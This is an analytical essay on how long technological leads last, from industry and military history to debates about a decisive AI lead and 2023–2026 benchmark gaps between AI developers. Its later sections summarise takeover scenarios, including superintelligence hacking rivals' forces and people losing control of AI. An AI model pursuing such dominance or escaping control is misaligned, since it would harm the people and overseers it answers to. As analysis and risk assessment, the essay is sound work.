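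Lags look longer when researchers measure them by evidence that a firm has used an idea. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* traces citations to scientific papers and finds a typical lag of 3.3 years between firms, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. A firm may know about a discovery for years before citing it in its own work.

A whole industry takes even longer to catch up. Mansfield found that in the American coal, steel, railway and brewing industries, it generally took more than ten years after an important technique's first commercial use for all the major firms to start using it. A leader that loses its monopoly after three years may therefore still be ahead of most of its industry after ten.

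### From 33 years to three

During the twentieth century, competitors began entering new markets much sooner. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between a product's commercial introduction and the entry of later competitors for 46 major products. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute the fall largely to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage, and also to the growth of markets.

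Differences between the products could instead explain some of the fall. Forty-six products over a hundred years is only about nine for every twenty years, so one unusual product can change an average considerably. If eight products attract competitors after four years and a ninth after a hundred, the average is almost 15 years. Some early products may also have had markets too small for anyone to want to copy them. The Wrights' rivals, who badly wanted to fly, caught up in about three years, when the average interval was roughly ten times as long.

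The most recent products have had less time to show a long interval. If a product came out in 1980 and its first competitor appeared 33 years later, in 2013, any study in 2001 that included only products with competitors would have missed it. But this can't explain the whole fall, because researchers could have observed intervals of 10 or 15 years by 2001, and an average of 3.4 years means that very few were even that long.

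Other evidence suggests that technology really was moving faster. Mansfield reports that about 27 percent of the technologies that American multinationals transferred to their subsidiaries in developed countries between 1960 and 1968 were less than five years old, compared with about 75 percent between 1969 and 1978. Because these transfers took place within firms, the figures show faster movement across borders rather than faster copying by rivals. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a review of research on early entrants, concludes that competitors seem to imitate products, or replace them with substitutes, sooner than in the past. Copying has probably become faster, but measuring by how much would require comparing similar products in both periods.

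This trend is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's finding that weapons have become harder to imitate. A company entering a market needs only a product good enough to sell, while an air force wants to match the best fighter in the world. Companies can also hire each other's engineers and buy parts from the same suppliers, which is much harder for a military trying to copy a secret weapon.

### Whether followers try harder

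How long a lead lasts also depends on which firm works harder to improve. In economists' models of such races, that depends on what each firm stands to gain or lose.

Suppose the leader earns $60 million a year and the follower earns nothing. If the leader introduced an improved product first, its profit would rise to $100 million. If the follower introduced it first, the follower would earn $50 million and the leader's profit would fall to $30 million. Compared with today, the improvement is worth $50 million a year to the follower but only $40 million to the leader, because the leader would be replacing a product that already makes money. Economists call this cannibalisation. But if the leader expects the follower to succeed soon, it would earn $100 million by introducing the product first and $30 million otherwise. The improvement is then worth $70 million to the leader, which gives it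 a stronger reason to hurry than the follower has, a motive economists call pre-emption.

In Jennifer Reinganum's models from the early 1980s, nobody knows when research will succeed, and the leader keeps earning money in the meantime. The leader therefore has less reason to hurry, so the follower may do more research.

Many models of R&D races assume that a firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending. If a firm spends enough to have a 2 percent chance of success each month, the chance is still 2 percent after ten years of failure. Past research doesn't help, so no firm can be ahead in knowledge. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski 2003) instead lets firms build on what they have learned. Under some conditions, the firm that is behind then works to catch up. In other models, a firm that is far enough behind gives up because it would probably lose even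 if it kept spending.

Lerner's *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997) tested these ideas on makers of computer disk drives and found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. Lerner controlled for differences in technological opportunity and access to finance, and for firms entering and leaving the industry. The effect was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants. He expected this, because firms there have less reason to react to any particular rival.

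The economist Igami used data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to estimate how much each motive mattered. Established firms had strong reasons to pre-empt newcomers and could innovate much more cheaply, but still innovated later. Cannibalisation explained at least 51 percent of the delay. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which covers the same industry from 1977 to 1997, finds that leadership persists in mature generations of a product. Small firms tend to market their inventions themselves when they start a new generation or improve a young one, and to license them in a mature generation. A follower in this industry therefore had its best chance of overtaking the leader when a new kind of drive appeared.

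Disk drives are only one industry, and governments don't compete for profit, but governments can face a similar choice. When Britain launched the *Dreadnought* in 1906, it reduced the value of its own older battleships, the largest such fleet in the world. Other navies were already planning similar ships, so Britain would have lost the advantage of its older fleet anyway.

### Money and organisation

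According to the political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, as Brow describes it, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it requires and how much a military has to change to use it. Rivals can quickly adopt a cheap innovation that fits their existing units. If an innovation is expensive, fewer countries can afford it, and the others look for another way to restore the balance. Even a rich country may be slow to adopt an innovation if its armed forces can't or won't reorganise.

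The synchronised machine gun of 1915 spread quickly. The gear was cheap compared with an aircraft, squadrons could use it without reorganising, and Britain had its first example at the front within nine months of Germany.

Aircraft carriers have spread slowly because they require a very expensive ship, suitable aircraft and escorts, and crews with years of practice flying from a moving deck. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and China put its first carrier into service in 2012. China was poor for most of that time and kept its navy close to home, so the 94-year gap does not show how long a determined follower needs. Japan and the United States, which already had large navies, each had a carrier by the end of 1922. The theory is therefore most useful for predicting which countries will follow quickly.

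The atomic bomb was very expensive, but the Soviet Union matched it in four years because Stalin was willing to spend almost anything on it. German radar in 1940 shows that money alone is not enough, since Germany had good radar sets but no national system for using them.

The theory's weak point is that money is much easier to measure in advance than an organisation's ability to change. If historians judge that ability by how quickly a military adopted the innovation, the theory can explain any outcome.

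### Brow's comparison of radar, atomic bombs and stealth

Brow compared the three technologies to find out what makes a military lead last. He examined four variables:

- **Political context** means the relations between the competing states and the balance of power around them.
- **Capacity** covers science, industry and resources. Brow measured it with an index of each country's share of the world's military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population.
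- **Security** is how well a state keeps its work secret.
- **Systemic integration** means combining a technology with other equipment, an organisation and a strategy, as Britain did when it linked radar to its fighters.

He concluded that systemic integration and an unstable political setting mattered most. He ranked capacity lower because a country without it can't compete at all. He also ranked security low, because secrecy can prolong a lead only slightly and rivals look for an answer as soon as they see the technology in use.

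His ranking of security is doubtful on his own evidence. He says spies gave the Soviet Union at least two years' notice of plutonium weapons and considerably shortened its work. If better security had delayed the Soviet bomb by one year, the American monopoly would have lasted a quarter longer.

The evidence for systemic integration is partly circular. Brow counts Britain as the leader in radar because it had a better system, not better sets. He used integration to help decide who was ahead, so the case can't also show that integration caused the lead. In the atomic case, he says, both countries integrated the weapons so thoroughly into their strategies that neither gained an edge. Stealth is therefore the best case for his conclusion, since pairing stealth aircraft with precision-guided bombs made both more useful.

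An unstable setting does not reliably produce a long lead either. Britain's radar lead in the unstable Europe of 1940 was the shortest of the three, and the atomic monopoly lasted longer in a superpower rivalry that Brow considers stable. The stealth lead was the longest, largely because the Soviet Union collapsed. Brow's two main variables may explain how a country gains a lead better than they explain how long it keeps one. He writes that the length depends primarily on whether an adversary can match the leader's technical skill.

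Three cases are too few to settle the matter anyway. Even if each of four variables could only be high or low, there would be 16 combinations, and three cases cover at most three of them. All three are also cases in which Brow thought someone had gained an advantage. German jet fighters, which were far ahead of their rivals but achieved little, would have been a useful comparison. Brow's answer to how long leads last is "it depends", which he calls wholly unsatisfying.

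### The studies side by side

| Study | Sample | What it examined | Result | Kind of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield, on leaks | 100 American firms | Time until rivals learn of development decisions and product details | 12–18 months for decisions, about a year for details | Time before rivals have the information |
| Mansfield, on imitation | 48 products in four industries | Imitator's development time compared with the innovator's | 70 percent on average | Time to match, counted from when the follower starts |
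| Levin and colleagues | 650 managers in 130 lines of business | Estimated time to duplicate an innovation | Usually 1–3 years for major innovations | Time to match well enough to affect the market |
| *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* | Citations to scientific papers | Most frequent citation lag | 3.3 years between firms | Time before others use an idea |
| Agarwal and Gort | 46 major products, 1887–1986 | Time from commercial introduction to competitors' entry | Fell from almost 33 years to 3.4 | Time without competitors |
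| Lerner | Disk-drive makers | Which firms innovate more | Firms behind the leader | No length; whether followers try harder |
| Igami | Disk-drive makers, 1981–98 | Why established firms innovate later than newcomers | Cannibalisation explains at least 51 percent of the delay | Newcomers' lead over established firms |
| Horowitz | Military innovations | What governs their spread | Cost and the need to reorganise | Time until rivals adopt an innovation |
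| Brow | Radar, atomic bombs and stealth | How long a military advantage lasted | About 9 months, 4 years and nearly 20 years | Time until a rival matches or counters the advantage |

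## Arguments from these histories about AI, 2014 to 2026

Since 2014, writers on AI have used the history of technological leads to ask whether the first developer of a very capable system could dominate everyone else. Past leads of months or years can't settle this on their own, because AI might improve much faster than aircraft or bombs did. Much of the disagreement is about how to compare a lead in a slowly improving technology with a lead in one that improves quickly.

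### Bostrom's six races

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the time gap between the leading project and its nearest rival with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level to far greater ability. If the takeoff lasts only hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish it before anyone else starts, and may then have a decisive strategic advantage. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none of them need be far ahead.

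To estimate the gap, Bostrom listed six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The last column of the table gives other reasonable ways to count.

| Technology | First | Bostrom's gap | Another count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | 49 months | 74 months until the Soviet Union dropped one from an aircraft |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | 36 months | 9 months to the first Soviet bomb that used fusion |
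| Satellite | Soviet Union | 4 months | – |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month | 10 months to the first American in orbit |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months | 15-month Soviet lead in test flights |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 months | – |

Bostrom's figures are roughly right for the events he chose, and he warns that a gap depends on which capabilities are counted as equivalent. His list dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, but his 36-month gap fits only the two-stage bomb of 1955, which he mentions in a note. The one-month gap in human spaceflight compares Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth in April 1961 with Alan Shepard's suborbital flight in May. For intercontinental missiles, which country was ahead also depends on the event chosen.

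He concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. The median of the six gaps is 20 months, but three are under five months and the other three are at least three years. The short gaps all come from rocketry, where both countries had been working in parallel for years. They show who finished first but provide little evidence of how quickly a rival can copy something it has just seen.

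Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might resemble AI more closely, because nobody has to build factories to use them. His example was public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas by the early 1970s and kept them secret. University researchers found the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

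A leader could also win with a gap shorter than the takeoff. Bostrom imagined a one-year takeoff and a leader six months ahead. The AI takes nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than all outside work does, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before its rival, which started in month 6, reaches the nine-month point. He compared the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first rider reaches the top and speeds down the other side. None of his six races shows this pattern, because the technologies in them, such as the atomic bomb, did not help their owners design better versions.

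Paul Christiano replied in a guest contribution to Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the book. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime at least through one country or alliance. A small group that gets ahead still does less research than everyone else combined, and it usually earns more by selling its technology than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would then be equivalent to $10 trillion a year, still only about an eighth of the world economy at the time.

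One commenter objected that the team would not have to outproduce the whole world, because it could aim at a small but crucial part, such as the armed forces, or steal what others made. Christiano answered that governments were more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than to let it rob them. But he agreed that a very rapid jump in ability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone.

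Another commenter proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states with millions of people. Others pointed out that many local enemies of those empires had joined the Spanish, and that European diseases had killed much of the population. The conquests show that a small group can overthrow a much larger society. But the two sides had developed separately for thousands of years, so the case is little evidence about leads between rivals who can watch and copy each other.

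### Kokotajlo's thirty-year lead

In 2019 Kokotajlo challenged the view that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects sharing the progress and none getting far ahead. He accepted the speed but put the chance that one project would be able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

His argument began with the claim that a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era. To compare countries from different times, he borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use. A player with D more points than an opponent wins with a probability of about

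P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

An advantage of 400 points therefore gives about a 91 percent chance. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had such an advantage over the entire world of 1910. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. His evidence was that new warships and aircraft quickly made old ones useless, and that a few advanced countries had divided up most of the world as colonies.

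This is plausible for battles. The best fighter plane of 1918 would have had no chance against a jet of 1948. But conquest also requires armies to occupy territory and factories to supply them, and Germany in 1939 had less than 5 percent as many people as the world had in 1910. American officers in 1949 did not expect even 133 atomic bombs to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. Kokotajlo said that he was no historian, and the 30-year figure is a guess.

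He then divided the 30-year lead by the speed of progress. If everything happens 10 times faster, a 3-year lead is worth as much as a 30-year lead was before. If it happens 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years, or a little under four months, is enough.

To examine whether one project could get that far ahead, Kokotajlo modeled projects that make discoveries and either publish them or keep them private. Each project can use all the public discoveries but only its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries leads, and it can stay ahead even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total. He argued that faster research would not make spying much faster, because people and institutions would stay the same. The Soviet Union, after all, had needed four years to build a bomb despite its spies in the Manhattan Project. He also expected investors or governments to support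 a leading project for about five years, so it would not have to sell its discoveries.

One objection to the idea that hoarding works is that no country conquered the world this way during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo replied that Britain had tried to keep its machines and experts at home, but that more leaks out of a whole economy than out of a single project. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769, and Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, was running similar machines in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. The export bans may have helped Britain keep this lead for about 21 years, well short of 30.

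Kokotajlo also imagined a leader whose one-year lead shrinks to six months during the takeoff. He wrote that those six months would be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the old speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast for six months to equal 30 years.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

A few months after publishing the essay, Kokotajlo realised that he had made a serious mistake in it by confusing a lead in private ideas with a lead in time.

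Suppose the leader has 30 ideas its rivals lack. If the rest of the world produces 10 new ideas a year and the rivals can use them all, they will need three years to have as many as the leader has now. If the world produces 100 a year, they will need less than four months. The leader is 30 ideas ahead in both cases, but its lead in time is nine-tenths shorter in the second because the rest of the world produces ideas faster.

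Acceleration therefore doesn't help the leader in the way Kokotajlo had assumed. If a 30-year lead was decisive when the world produced 10 ideas a year, a decisive lead amounts to 300 ideas.

| New ideas a year | Lead from 30 private ideas | Lead needed for dominance (300 ideas) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 30 years |
| 100 | about 4 months | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 11 days | about 4 months |

The leader has a tenth of what it needs, however fast the field moves. To benefit from the acceleration, it would have to add to its private ideas as fast as the field speeds up.

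Kokotajlo explained the difference with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car passes each point three seconds after the first. Two projects behave like this if they keep all their ideas private and follow the same path. A three-year lead then remains three years, which at 100 ideas a year equals 300 ideas. His original conclusion holds in this case.

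Most ideas in AI have been public. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader finds 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 percent from published work. The published work speeds up the leader and the follower equally. The leader gets a little further ahead, but the follower now needs much less time to cover the distance between them.

For example, suppose that 90 new ideas become public each year, the leader finds 10 more in private, and its rival finds none. A leader that starts with 30 private ideas has 40 after a year, which the rival could match in a little over five months. To be three years ahead, the leader would need 270 private ideas, which it would reach after 24 years.

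Kokotajlo concluded that this effect makes it hard for any one project to become dominant when many projects share in the progress, which is nearly the opposite of what he had first argued. He still thought dominance was more likely with AI than in earlier eras, because leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research does. He thought a single company that did about 30 percent of the important research when the takeoff began might have enough of a lead to become dominant.

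He left open whether power depends on a lead in ideas or a lead in time. One test he suggested was whether the number of years needed for dominance had fallen as the world produced ideas faster. The history of fighter aircraft suggests that fewer years are needed when technology improves faster. A 15-year lead would have been overwhelming in 1950, when jets had replaced biplanes, but the American F-15 was still one of the best fighters in the world 15 years after it entered service.

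An idea gives no military power until someone has built and fielded the weapon, which takes time. At Dieppe in 1942, for example, Britain had a better Spitfire, but most of its pilots were still flying the old one. If AI speeds up invention much more than manufacturing, a leader could have hundreds of new designs but almost none of them in the field.

### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known recent argument that a short lead could be decisive. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the coalition's 1991 victory over Iraq to illustrate how decisive a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can be. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that even a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

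He connected the two figures by supposing that superintelligent AI could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. That is at least 10 times the normal speed, so a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress. A one-year lead would equal about 10 years, and a six-month lead about 5. For six months to equal 20 years, progress would have to be 40 times the normal speed.

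The claim about months therefore needs a separate argument. Aschenbrenner wrote that a few months could separate human-level AI from AI far better than any person. The better AI might then disable a rival's forces by hacking them, or threaten its leaders with small drones or new biological weapons. The Gulf War is no evidence for this, because the coalition won with thousands of weapons it had built over many years.

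Even the figure of 20 to 30 years is only a rough impression. Iraq flew some MiG-29s, which entered Soviet service seven years after the American F-15s that shot several of them down. Its best tanks, T-72s, were about a dozen years older in design than the newest American tanks, although much of its other equipment was older still. The gap may therefore have been smaller than Aschenbrenner thought, which would seem to help his case, since a shorter lead in AI would then match it. But if Biddle is right, the coalition's technology was so effective partly because the Iraqis made basic mistakes, and a similarly small gap might not be decisive against China if its forces avoided them.

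A leader would also have to build what its AI invented. Aschenbrenner expected robots to do this and thought the economy might grow by tens of percent a year. If both sides' economies grew by 30 percent a year, however, a one-year lead would give the leader only 30 percent more output than its rival, even if its research were decades ahead.

Aschenbrenner had a second reason for wanting a long lead. He thought the leader might have to stop for six months in the middle of the takeoff to make sure it could control its AI. A leader that is two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead after the pause. One that is two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not pause. These figures assume the rival keeps going at full speed. The Wright brothers kept their lead through a much longer break because their rivals were so slow, but they could not have counted on that.

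Aschenbrenner wrote that once its victory was clear, the United States should offer China and other rivals a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous AI. He called this the path that the world had taken with nuclear weapons. But the American lead in nuclear weapons did not bring about an agreement while it lasted. In 1946, when the United States had the only atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came in 1968, after five countries had tested them.

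Aschenbrenner doubted that the American lead in AI was safe. He thought China could build enough computing power and steal the most important methods, some of which a person could explain in an hour-long phone call. His forecast of dominance therefore depends on much better security at the AI companies.

### Alexander and Ding on ordinary technologies

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, argues that most important technologies have had no winner whose success changed the balance of power. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates became rich from electricity, cars and computers, but every developed country now has all three technologies.

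Alexander distinguished technologies that a country either has or lacks, such as the atomic bomb, from those that improve by degrees. He put AI in the second group, along with stealth bombers, because a country two years behind still has AI, only slightly worse AI. He made an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which a country six months behind might find that its rival had gained centuries of technology overnight. But he thought nobody could keep control of an AI that changed so quickly. In his view, people who treat AI as an ordinary technology have no reason to fear losing the race, while those who expect a fast takeoff should worry more about safety than about who is first.

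Alexander's account of the atomic bomb and the stealth bomber does not match their history well. He wrote that after the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were only slightly less stealthy, but no other country had a stealth aircraft in service for about 34 years. The atomic bomb also came gradually, since the United States took years to build a large stockpile. Still, stealth supports his broader point, because 34 years of superiority did not let the United States dominate Russia or China.

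In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that such technologies do change the balance of power, but slowly and in favour of the country that uses them most widely. Between 1870 and 1914 Britain, France and Germany were scientifically ahead of the United States and built sophisticated machine tools. But American companies adopted such tools across many more industries, and the United States became the world's largest economic power.

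Ding attributed this mainly to training. The Morrill Act funded a public university in every American state, and many of these universities taught practical engineering. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained plenty, but its engineers concentrated on theory and had weak links with industry.

New technologies take a long time to come into widespread use. Britain developed a cheap way to make wrought iron in the late 1700s, but Ding dates its main effect on growth to about 1815, after iron machinery had spread. If AI follows a similar path, its effect on national productivity may not appear until about four decades after the breakthroughs of the 2010s. Ding noted that in a 2018 survey, only 3 percent of American firms were adopting AI. The share has risen considerably since then, so AI may be spreading faster than the technologies he studied.

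Ding and Aschenbrenner partly address different questions. Ding studied how countries became richer than others over several decades, while Aschenbrenner asked whether one country could defeat another within a few years. Ding's cases also come from a time when people had to do all the work of adapting a new technology to each industry. If AI could do much of that work itself, it might spread faster than those technologies did. Until it can, a country that invents the best AI but uses it little may gain less than a rival that uses slightly older systems throughout its economy.

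### Ideas that nobody can hoard

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist in the US Army, applied a similar argument to military AI in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He wrote that the ideas behind AI cross borders so easily that no country can keep them for itself, and called this "idea fluidity". Physicists everywhere have long known the science of the atomic bomb, but the materials are so scarce that only nine countries have built one. AI companies publish many of their methods in detail, and other companies around the world can buy the chips.

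Dotterrer's examples include the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, after which outside programmers produced improved versions within weeks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which combined methods from Western research and rivalled the best American systems. Other Chinese companies built on DeepSeek's work within months. Dotterrer estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by three months.

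In Kokotajlo's model, this is a world where nearly every idea is public, so leads in time are short. Dotterrer concluded that the advantage goes to whoever puts new AI into service first. That requires computing power that works on ships and at remote bases, engineers who understand military problems, and an army that promotes them. He criticised the US Army because officers who complete its AI training programme are less likely than others to be promoted.

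The synchronised machine gun fits Dotterrer's argument well. The idea was public before the war, and Germany gained its lead in 1915 by being the first to put a working version into service. But the example shows that AI is less unusual than he suggests. Leads in First World War fighters lasted only six to ten months, whereas he wrote that rivals in earlier competitions needed years or decades to catch up.

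His evidence also comes mostly from ideas companies published, models they released and one model that leaked, so it can't show how long a company could keep an idea it really wanted to hide. Kokotajlo had expected the leading companies to stop publishing as the takeoff approached, and if they do, past rates of diffusion may be a poor guide to future ones.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first would bring dominance. They argue that a decisive advantage may depend on the size of the lead over a rival rather than on reaching a particular level of AI. If AI improves in steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. The leader would then have to pull far ahead, which its rivals could prevent.

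Rivals could steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. Most observers put the AI companies at level two or three. A thief who copies a model's trained parameters gets the finished product but still needs the computers and skill to run and improve it.

A rival that expected to lose could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. In the preventive war that some Americans wanted in the late 1940s, the leader would have attacked a follower. A follower that sees an attack as its last chance to avoid domination may be more willing than a leader to take the risk.

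Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The table gives the payoffs for one country.

| | Rival does not race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country does not race | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a mutual race should be worth 1 instead of 2, because a race leaves less time for safety work and makes nuclear war more likely. Each country would still do better by racing, since 1 is more than the 0 it gets by holding back while its rival races, and the 4 it gets by racing alone is more than the 3 it gets if both hold back. But if leads in AI are short or rivals can easily counter them, racing alone might be worth only 2. A country would then do better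 to hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same, but to race if it expected its rival to race, so trust would become the main problem.

The length of a lead affects the case for racing as well as the outcome of a race. But a government that expects a short lead might still race for economic benefits, or because it thinks there is a small chance that the lead will be decisive.

Matthew Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the United States could lose the race, that the race could start a war and that people could lose control of AI altogether. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. The history of radar gives this view some support, since each side often countered the other's devices long before it could have matched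 them. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expected superintelligence to find hidden submarines and make missile defences far more effective. The Gulf War offers no evidence on this point because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

Rendall and colleagues are uncertain whether a country would go to war to stop a rival's AI. Both China and the United States have nuclear weapons, and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving explosively.

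They also point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. Even missiles were hard to count, as the imaginary missile gap of the late 1950s showed. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and they fear that an American attempt to win could provoke it to start.

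## How long leads in AI have lasted since 2023

After its release in March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable language model in the world for almost a year. From then until June 2026, no other model kept first place for more than 98 days. The American lead over China has lasted much longer. Chinese developers keep matching older American models, but in most recent estimates this takes them six to eight months, and American developers release better models in the meantime.

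### The best model in the world

Epoch AI ranks models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. Epoch calculates the scores with a statistical model that estimates each AI model's capability and each test's difficulty together. A simple average would be unfair because some tests are much harder than others and developers don't run every model on every test. GPT-4 scores about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

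Epoch counted the days between successive releases of models that beat every earlier one. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. That was the first of 17 lead changes by June 2026, and the new leaders stayed ahead for a median of about seven weeks. The table shows the longest leads.

| Model | Took the lead | Days in front | Overtaken by |
|---|---|---|---|
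| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 June 2024 | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | 10 June 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

Companies lead for longer than their individual models do, because they often replace their own leading model with a better one. OpenAI led for 194 days, first with o1-mini and then with o1. The shortest leads in First World War fighters lasted about as long, and they were also held by a side rather than a single design.

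Some of the 17 changes were tiny, because Epoch counts any increase in the score as a new lead, even one well within the margin of error. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro kept first place with a score of 161.3 against 161.0 for Claude Fable 5, although either model's true score could plausibly have been between about 158 and 169. Epoch also recalculates old scores when it adds tests. In its figures from May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead on 19 February and held it for two weeks. In the next edition, its score was 1.5 points lower and it never took the lead.

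### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can take them back, so the lag of open-weight models behind the best models shows how soon a capability becomes available to everyone. Epoch AI found that this lag averaged four months in early 2026, slightly longer than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which that day's best open-weight model would have matched the best model of any kind.

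The four-month figure counts statistical ties as catching up. Requiring a higher score gives six months, which fits the size of the gap better. The best score rose by about 11 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, so the average gap of eight points represents about six months of progress. Even six months may be too short, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones.

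The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, some suitable for beginners and others for people with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

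AISI also asked the models to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight models may trail further on long tasks than on short ones, although AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the unusually large jump that two American models had made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October, that puts GLM-5.3, the next version, six to seven months behind on a separate index of cyber ability. The two organisations use different tests, so the lag may not have grown, but it had not clearly kept shrinking.

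AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models before attackers have equally good models without safeguards. But an older model can still do damage. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

### American and Chinese models

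Every model that has set a record on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's evaluators, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar figure with their own tests. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had yet tested, was about eight months behind. CAISI treats AI models as students and test questions as an exam. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the chance that the model answers correctly is

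p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities into ratings. A model rated 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5, which came out one day before DeepSeek V4 Pro, was rated 1,260, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was rated 800. That 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

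DeepSeek's own results put its model only about two months behind. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, including some that developers could not have prepared their models for. The table shows how much the estimated gap depends on the choice of tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (public) | 96% | 90% |
| School mathematics competition (public) | 99% | 96% |
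| Repairing software (public) | 81% | 74% |
| Hacking challenges (public) | 71% | 32% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 79% | 46% |
| Translating programs between computer languages (not public) | 78% | 44% |

Secrecy can't be the only reason for the larger gaps, because the hacking challenges were public too. On the easier tests, both models score close to full marks, so neither can lead by much.

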